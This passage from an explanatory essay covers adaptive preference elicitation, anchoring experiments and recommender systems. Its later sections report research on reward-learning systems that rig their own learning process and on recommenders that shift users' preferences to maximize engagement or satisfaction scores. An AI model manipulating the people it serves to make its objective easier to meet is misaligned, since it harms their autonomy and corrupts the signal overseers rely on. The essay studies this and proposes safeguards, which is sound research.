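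Danaf and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of 10,000 people choosing among monthly transport plans over 16 rounds. The first two rounds showed random plans, and the later ones showed plans that the software expected each person to like. The true average value of including public transport was 1.0. The estimate was 0.985 with all 16 rounds but 1.911 with only the third, because the analysis then ignored the choices that had led the software to show those plans. With rounds 3 to 16, the estimate was 1.001, but the estimate of the average appeal of having any plan at all was still significantly off. *A control-function correction for endogeneity in random coefficients models* (Danaf, Guevara and Ben-Akiva, 2023) proposes a statistical correction for recommender systems that cannot use each user's full history.

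These results complicate the advice to give old answers less weight when preferences seem to have changed. If the new preference is unrelated to the old one, the old answers contain no information about it and leaving them out does no harm. But if the preference has not actually changed, leaving them out removes the answers that explain why the software asked its later questions. It is safer to keep all the answers in a model that allows the preference weights to change. Danaf and colleagues note that their argument extends to changing preferences only if the model represents the change explicitly.

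### When the model is wrong

The selection rule also drops out if the response model is wrong, but the estimate is then calculated with the wrong formula, and the choice of questions can determine which wrong weight the software reports. For example, the earlier decision maker with a bonus for policies that give pedestrians at least 6 answers "C over B" and "A over D", and no single weight fits both answers. If the software keeps asking about B and C, its estimate will fall below 1/2, and if it keeps asking about A and D, the estimate will rise above 6/11.

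The likelihood argument also does not rule out bias from a noise model that allows for too few mistakes, or from questions that change what the person wants.

### Checking an adaptive session

The analyst should save every question and answer in order, including practice questions and initial ratings, because nobody can calculate the likelihood correctly without the early answers. The log should also contain the rule for choosing questions, its settings, the pairs it could choose from and any random numbers it used, so that others can reproduce the session.

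With this log, the analyst can test the procedure on a simulated decision maker who has the estimated weights and makes errors at the estimated rate. After a thousand simulated sessions, the average estimate should be close to the weights the analyst put in. If it is 10% too high, the estimate from the real session may well be too high by a similar amount. This test finds bias from the selection rule, but it cannot reveal a wrong utility formula, because the simulated person follows the same formula.

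Random audit questions can also reveal a wrong formula. Before the session, the analyst draws some pairs at random from the whole front and decides when to ask about them. For the junction, the analyst could draw eight questions from the ten possible pairs and spread them over the session. The program that chooses the other questions must not use the answers to these eight. If it did, those answers would influence later questions, and leaving them out of the fit would create the missing-answer problem again.

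After the session, the analyst fits the model to the other answers and uses it to predict the audit answers. The test should compare the predicted probabilities with the actual answers and also count how often the model picked the right policy. Suppose one policy is better by 1 point and the noise scale is 1, so the probability of choosing it should be 73%. If all the estimated weights are 50% too high, the model predicts 82%. It still picks the right policy but is too confident. After the test, the analyst can estimate the final weights from all the answers, including the audit answers.

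With eight answers, the analyst can detect only a serious failure. A model that predicts 80% of answers correctly, as it should, will still get four or fewer of the eight right in about 6% of sessions. If its true success rate is only 60%, it will do that badly in 41% of sessions, so the analyst would miss the problem more often than not. When several people go through the same procedure, the analyst should combine their audit results.

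Researchers have used fixed test questions to compare whole interviews in this way. In the Sawtooth Software proceedings, Johnson and Orme compared an adaptive interview about laptops with a conventional one. Both predicted a separate group's choices about equally well, with average errors of 4.52 and 4.49 percentage points. On a harder question, which offered each person the laptops they had chosen in earlier test questions, the adaptive interview predicted 61% of choices correctly and the conventional one 50%. The adaptive interview also took twice as long and asked about features that people insisted on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing questions adaptively, but it suggests that an adaptive interview can predict choices well even though its questions depend on earlier errors.

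Audit questions also help check whether an apparent change of preference is real. If the estimated weight on drivers falls during the session, the analyst can compare early and late answers to the same randomly chosen pairs. If those answers stay the same, the fall may come from the choice of questions and is not a reason to discard the early answers.

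## Whether the questions change the preferences themselves

Audit questions can show whether the estimated weights predict the decision maker's answers, but not whether the same person would have answered differently after another set of questions. If the session changed what the decision maker wants, even a model that fits every answer may describe a preference that the software helped to create.

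### Discovered or constructed

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but answer impulsively at first in unfamiliar situations. Practice, feedback and a reason to be careful gradually bring their answers into line with those preferences. By contrast, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no stored preference to report, so they construct one when asked, and the result depends on how the question is put.

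The two views make different predictions. If the decision maker at the junction already has a weight of 0.6 before the session starts, a session that opens at A and one that opens at E should eventually lead to the same answers. If the weight forms during the session, the two sessions may never lead to the same answers, however long they last.

Even if elicitation constructs preferences, not every answer is equally possible. Suppose the decision maker has no exact weight but would reject any weight outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The answers are then fixed except on the four comparisons that reversed when the new school lowered the weight from 0.6 to 0.4. One of these is between B and C, and it determines the recommendation because only those two policies can be best within the range.

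### Putting a price on an unpleasant noise

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences when asked about them comes from six experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). In the first, 55 business students saw products such as wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. They said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a trackball.

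People may have vague ideas about keyboard prices, so the main experiments used something without a market price. In one of them, 132 students listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. One group then considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents to listen again, another considered an offer of 50 cents, and a third considered no offer. Every student then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound, three times each. After each answer, the computer drew a random price. If the drawn price was higher than the student's, the student heard the sound and received the drawn amount, so honest answers were the best strategy.

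The average price was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents without an anchor. All three groups asked for more money for longer sounds, with about the same ratios between their prices for different durations. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine trials, although the students kept hearing the sound. This counts against a simple version of discovery, in which experience alone is enough. But the students already knew how unpleasant the sound was, and they could not learn from hearing it again whether they had asked for too much.

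In another experiment, 53 students bid against each other in groups of six to eight. The three lowest bidders listened to the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. The average bids show what Ariely and colleagues call coherent arbitrariness.

| Length of the sound | Bid after a 10-cent anchor | Bid after a $1 anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $0.24 | $0.47 |
| 30 seconds | $0.38 | $1.32 |
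| 60 seconds | $0.67 | $2.11 |

The experimenter wrote all the bids on a board, and over nine rounds the bids within most groups moved closer together, but they did not converge between groups with different anchors. Similarly, a committee that comes to agree during a session may have settled on a value that depends on how the session began. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight groups and members could see each other's bids.

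The order of the questions also affected the prices students gave. In a version with longer sounds and higher payments, students asked for $5.16 on average to hear 600 seconds of the sound if that was their first question, but $7.15 if they had already priced 100 and 300 seconds. For 100 seconds, they asked for $3.78 when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. Students seem to have set a first price and then adjusted it up or down for the next duration.

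### Why consistent answers prove so little

Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern with a shopper who would pay between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If the shopper agrees, for whatever reason, to pay $25 for the average bottle, the rare one must be worth more than $25 to them. The first answer constrains all the later ones even though it was arbitrary. Someone who remembers every earlier choice and wants to be consistent will never contradict themselves, even if they had no preference to begin with.

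The same thing can happen at the junction. The decision maker with a range from 0.4 to 0.6 might choose C over B because C appeared first, conclude that pedestrians matter more to them, and answer every later question with a weight of 0.4. Their answers would then fit a linear utility and match on disguised repeats, and the model would predict their answers to the audit questions correctly. If B had appeared first, the same person might have passed all these tests with a weight of 0.6.

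Sensible responses to change are also weak evidence of stable preferences. Ariely and colleagues cite economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that people who chose at random from what they could afford would still, on average, buy less of a product when its price rose.

However, the effect of the anchors may be narrow. After pricing the long sounds, the students ranked 300 seconds of the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The price was $3.55 among students with low social security numbers and $5.76 among those with high ones, but the anchor made no significant difference to the ranking. The students may have had a stable view of how bad the sound was but no clear idea of how to express it in dollars.

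This also happens with scales other than money. In the last experiment, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the sound. To avoid the drink, those who had first considered one minute of the sound were willing to endure an average of 82 seconds of it, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes. A suggested rate of exchange between drivers' points and pedestrians' points could similarly influence even someone who can rank the policies reliably.

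### Later replications

The economists Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated part of this work and reported that they could not replicate it. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) combined earlier data with new replications and found that anchors generally affect how much people are willing to pay.

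*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* gathers 2,601 estimates of the anchoring effect on judgements of all kinds, not only prices. Judgements made after high and low anchors differ by 0.825 standard deviations on average, a large effect that remains large after correction for publication bias. The estimates vary a great deal, though, and the effect is small or absent when people see a number beforehand but do not have to compare anything with it.

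Anchoring also seems to depend on whether people think the number could be informative. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used anchors that participants knew were random and found almost no effect on the prices they gave for ordinary goods or lotteries. A social security number is also arbitrary, but some people may suspect that the experimenter chose to use it for a reason.

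This is a serious objection to the idea that any number can create a preference. It is less reassuring for interactive sessions, because the first solution shown does look informative. The decision maker knows that the software has searched thousands of possibilities and may reasonably assume that the first one it shows is good.

### Showing people what they undervalue

Someone whose tastes are fixed can also learn about them from what the software shows. Dzyabura and Hauser (2019), in *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights*, give the example of a car buyer who discovers during test drives that they had undervalued trunk space and overvalued sunroofs. Each drive changes how the buyer rates every other car, including the ones they have already rejected.

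A recommender that takes this into account should sometimes show cars other than the one the buyer is most likely to choose. Dzyabura and Hauser find that it does better to encourage people to look at products that differ widely, products they undervalue, and products on which the recommender's expectations differ from their own. In simulations, such recommendations worked best for novices and when the recommender had good information about what similar people end up wanting. With bad information, the same strategy would lead people to spend time on products from which they learn little.

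Suppose the decision maker's true weights are 0.6 on drivers and 0.4 on pedestrians, but they believe the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The city tries each timing plan for a week, and the decision maker sees how satisfied they are with it.

| Policy | Expected satisfaction | Actual satisfaction | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 2) | 4.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| B (8, 5) | 6.2 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| C (6, 7) | 6.6 | 6.4 | −0.2 |
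| D (4, 8) | 6.4 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| E (1, 9) | 5.8 | 4.2 | −1.6 |

Software that showed the policy the decision maker expects to like most would show C, but they have almost nothing to learn from it. They would learn far more from A and E, even though they expect to like A least and should end up choosing neither.

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, analyse this kind of learning mathematically. Their consumer has fixed tastes, gets a noisy impression of how good each experience was, and uses all past experiences to estimate the value of each feature, much as a statistician would fit a regression. After each experience, the consumer updates the estimated weights by

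(W × scores) / (1 + scores′ × W × scores) × surprise.

W is a matrix that describes how uncertain the consumer still is about each weight and how the uncertainties are related. If the uncertainties start out independent and as large as the noise in a single experience, the first update simplifies to

scores × surprise / (1 + sum of squared scores).

The squared scores of A and C both add up to 85, so the two can be compared directly. A week with A raises the estimated weights from (0.4, 0.6) to about (0.55, 0.63). The estimate for drivers moves most of the way to its true value. The estimate for pedestrians, which was already too high, rises a little further because the decision maker cannot tell which feature caused the pleasant surprise. A week with E then corrects this and brings the estimates to about (0.60, 0.40).

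A week with C instead lowers them to about (0.39, 0.58). The decision maker now expects C to be worth 6.40, which is what it gives them, and still prefers it to every other policy. They would learn nothing from more weeks with C, and they would stay with it although B would suit them better by 0.4 points. If the software asked, they would consistently answer "C over B".

Della Lena and colleagues point out that the consumer in their model has fixed tastes but still makes the shifting and locally inconsistent evaluations that other researchers attribute to constructed preferences. Such evaluations therefore do not prove that preferences are constructed. The model does not prove that they are discovered either, because it assumes that tastes are fixed and that the consumer remembers and analyses every experience correctly.

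It also depends on people having real experiences. A decision maker who reads "9 for drivers, 2 for pedestrians" on a screen won't be surprised if they apply their mistaken weights to the numbers. A trial at the junction could reveal the mistake, and perhaps so could a video simulation showing the queues and the people waiting to cross.

### How exposure can slow or misdirect learning

Someone who controls a person's experiences can also control what that person learns from them. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, a provider who knows the consumer's mistakes can combine features so that the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. At the junction, any policy with equal scores for drivers and pedestrians would have this effect. On average, it would be exactly as satisfying as the decision maker expected, so they would never learn that their weights were the wrong way round.

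A provider who does not know the mistakes can still slow learning by repeating combinations that the consumer has often experienced together. Varying the features in opposite directions breaks the familiar pattern and speeds up learning. For a decision maker who has only experienced C, the most informative change is close to the move from C to B, which gives drivers two points and takes two from pedestrians. The decision maker expects this move to make things worse by 0.4 but finds that it makes them better by 0.4.

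A monopolist in the model may profit from helping consumers discover a product they undervalue. But if consumers overrate a product and it brings in more than the best alternative would at that alternative's true value, the monopolist earns more by preserving the mistake.

A recommender that serves its users well can still leave them less able to choose for themselves. In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo simulated users on the MovieLens dataset of film ratings. Users who followed personalized recommendations got better films than users who explored alone, but they learned less about their own tastes and made worse choices when the recommender was unavailable. Randomly turning the recommender off a small share of the time restored almost all the learning and reduced satisfaction only slightly.

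### When the learner gains from the answer it records

The software's objective can reward it for changing the decision maker's preferences. Suppose a developer rewards the software for the decision maker's satisfaction with the recommended policy, measured by the weights recorded at the end of the session. With a weight of 0.6 on drivers, the best policy is B, worth 6.8. If the software could push the weight to 0.9, A would be worth 8.3, rising to 9 at a weight of 1. Extreme preferences are easier to satisfy here because each objective has a policy that scores 9 on it, while a person who cares about both has to compromise.

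In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study systems that learn what to optimize while already optimizing it. They call a learning process riggable if the system's choice of actions can shift the expected result of the learning. Such a system may steer the process towards a goal that is easy to achieve, avoid learning, or even choose actions that are worse under every candidate goal.

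A process can learn from new evidence without being riggable. In the earlier example with four equally likely weights and a noise scale of 1, the average weight starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.41 after "C over B" and rises to 0.59 after "B over C". Each answer has a probability of one half, so the expected average is still 0.5. If the response model is correct, this expectation is the same whichever question is asked.

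Now suppose people add half a point to whichever policy the session opened with, and the software's model doesn't account for this. If the session opens with C, the chance of "C over B" rises to 60%, and the expected estimate falls to 0.48. If it opens with B, the expected estimate rises to 0.52. The shift is small, but the software can produce it in every session by choosing the opening policy, so the process is riggable.

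A stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that it learns only about facts the system's actions cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and that the converse holds if the range of possible environments is rich enough. An uninfluenceable process could, for example, learn the weight the decision maker would have written down if the software had never asked anything. Using that weight as the target removes the incentive to manipulate, but it keeps the decision maker's early misconceptions. In the example with the mistaken weights, the software would have to treat 0.4 as correct.

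*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar incentive in recommenders that maximize long-term engagement. Such a recommender can benefit from shifting users' tastes towards content that is easy to supply. The researchers propose training a model on past interactions to predict the shifts a new recommender would cause, then penalizing shifts outside a range considered safe. In simulations, this prevented manipulation while keeping users engaged. With real users, the method would depend on predicting how people respond to a recommender nobody has used yet.

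### Which influence is legitimate

A ban on all influence over preferences would prevent the software from showing the decision maker what is achievable. But this kind of help is hard to distinguish from manipulation. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of defining a system's goal when preferences can change, and concluded that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The table applies six such definitions to the junction.

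| Standard | Consequence at the junction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the initial preference | Someone who began with a weight of 0.4 gets C | Early ignorance becomes permanent |
| Satisfy the final preference | The software benefits from pushing w towards 1 | Manipulation pays |
| Satisfy the preference held at each moment | Changing w early makes later satisfaction easier | Manipulation pays in long sessions |
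| Allow only changes that would have happened anyway | The school may change w, but the software may not | Nobody can observe those changes directly |
| Act only if every preference held along the way agrees | The software may replace A with B, but not C with B | It often has to do nothing |
| Plan only one step ahead | The software cannot plan a long campaign | It can still influence people by accident |

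The fourth standard is attractive for a news feed, where people would still form opinions without the recommender, but it fits elicitation less well. Most decision makers would never have thought about the junction's timing plans if nobody had asked, so there may be no natural preference to compare with. Preferences can also change in harmful ways without the software, for example if a lobby group is the only other source of information.

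The fifth standard can be too cautious. B is better than A whether the weight on drivers is 0.4 or 0.6, so both versions of the decision maker approve of moving from A to B. They disagree about moving from C to B. If C is already in place, the standard requires keeping it, even if the weight rose from 0.4 to 0.6 because the decision maker corrected a misunderstanding.

Software that plans only one step ahead gains nothing by sacrificing satisfaction now to change preferences later, but this also rules out good teaching. The software would have no reason to offer a week with A, because that week helps only when the decision maker later chooses B.

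Another approach is to ask people which kinds of influence they accept. A decision maker might agree in advance to be shown surprising alternatives and objections to their choices, but not to let the software hide policies from them. Advance consent is better evidence than approval afterwards, because a successful manipulation can also change what the person approves of. But people cannot foresee everything that might influence them, and the wording of the request for consent can itself affect their answer.

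### Randomizing the questions

These standards are of little use if nobody knows whether a session changes preferences. The most direct way to find out is to randomly assign people to different query policies (rules for choosing the questions), then ask everyone the same new questions.

At the junction, one group could start from A and another from E, both comparing policies near the current favourite. A third could see pairs drawn at random from the whole front. All three would get the same instructions and number of questions. Afterwards, everyone would choose between the same pairs of policies they had not seen before, with the order and left-right positions randomized. The researchers should fix these held-out questions before the experiment, and the people or software administering them should not have access to participants' group assignments.

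The researchers then compare the groups' actual choices without estimating anyone's weights, so statistical selection bias cannot create the difference. The questions in the laptop-bag survey were also randomized, but Hauser and Toubia compared estimated weights, which that bias does affect. Sun and colleagues randomized the suggested values in their rent experiment but did not ask people to choose between new apartments.

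Such an experiment needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% on a single held-out question, at the 5% significance level. Asking each person several held-out questions would reduce this number, though not in proportion, because one person's answers are correlated.

A difference between the groups' answers would show that the questions influenced them, but not whether people had discovered or constructed a preference. To find out, the researchers can let everyone experience the same wide range of policies, ask the held-out questions again, and repeat them a week later. If people are discovering fixed tastes, the groups' answers should converge, and those who had seen the least should change most. If they have constructed different preferences, the answers should continue to differ. Convergence towards the middle would suggest that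 a temporary influence had worn off.

Questions can change people's preferences even when the group averages are equal. Suppose an early question about B and C leads half of a group to commit to a weight of 0.4 and the other half to 0.6. The average is still 0.5, but later answers are more consistent with one another than they would have been without the early question. Researchers can detect this by asking the early question to only a random half of the participants and comparing how consistent the held-out answers are in the two halves.

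In recent research, Rafieian and Zuo hold out 20 films for each user and compare different ways of choosing what the user sees. But their users are simulated, with tastes taken from existing ratings, so the comparison can show whether a method learns those tastes more slowly but not whether it changes them.

The 2003 experiments came closer to the full design on a small scale. In one, 44 students priced three unpleasant sounds after considering payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. For the third sound, students who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. The first anchor still mattered more than the latest one, although the gap between the groups' averages had shrunk from 39 cents to 18.

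The students then faced a held-out choice between hearing the first sound again and having a finger squeezed in a vise. Of those who had started with the low payment, 72% chose the sound, compared with 64% of those who had started with the high one. Ariely and colleagues report that this difference is not significant and take it as a sign that the anchor changed the prices without changing how unpleasant the sound seemed. However, with only 22 students in each group, the true share choosing the sound could plausibly be anywhere from 19 percentage points lower to 35 points higher in the low-payment group than in the high-payment group.
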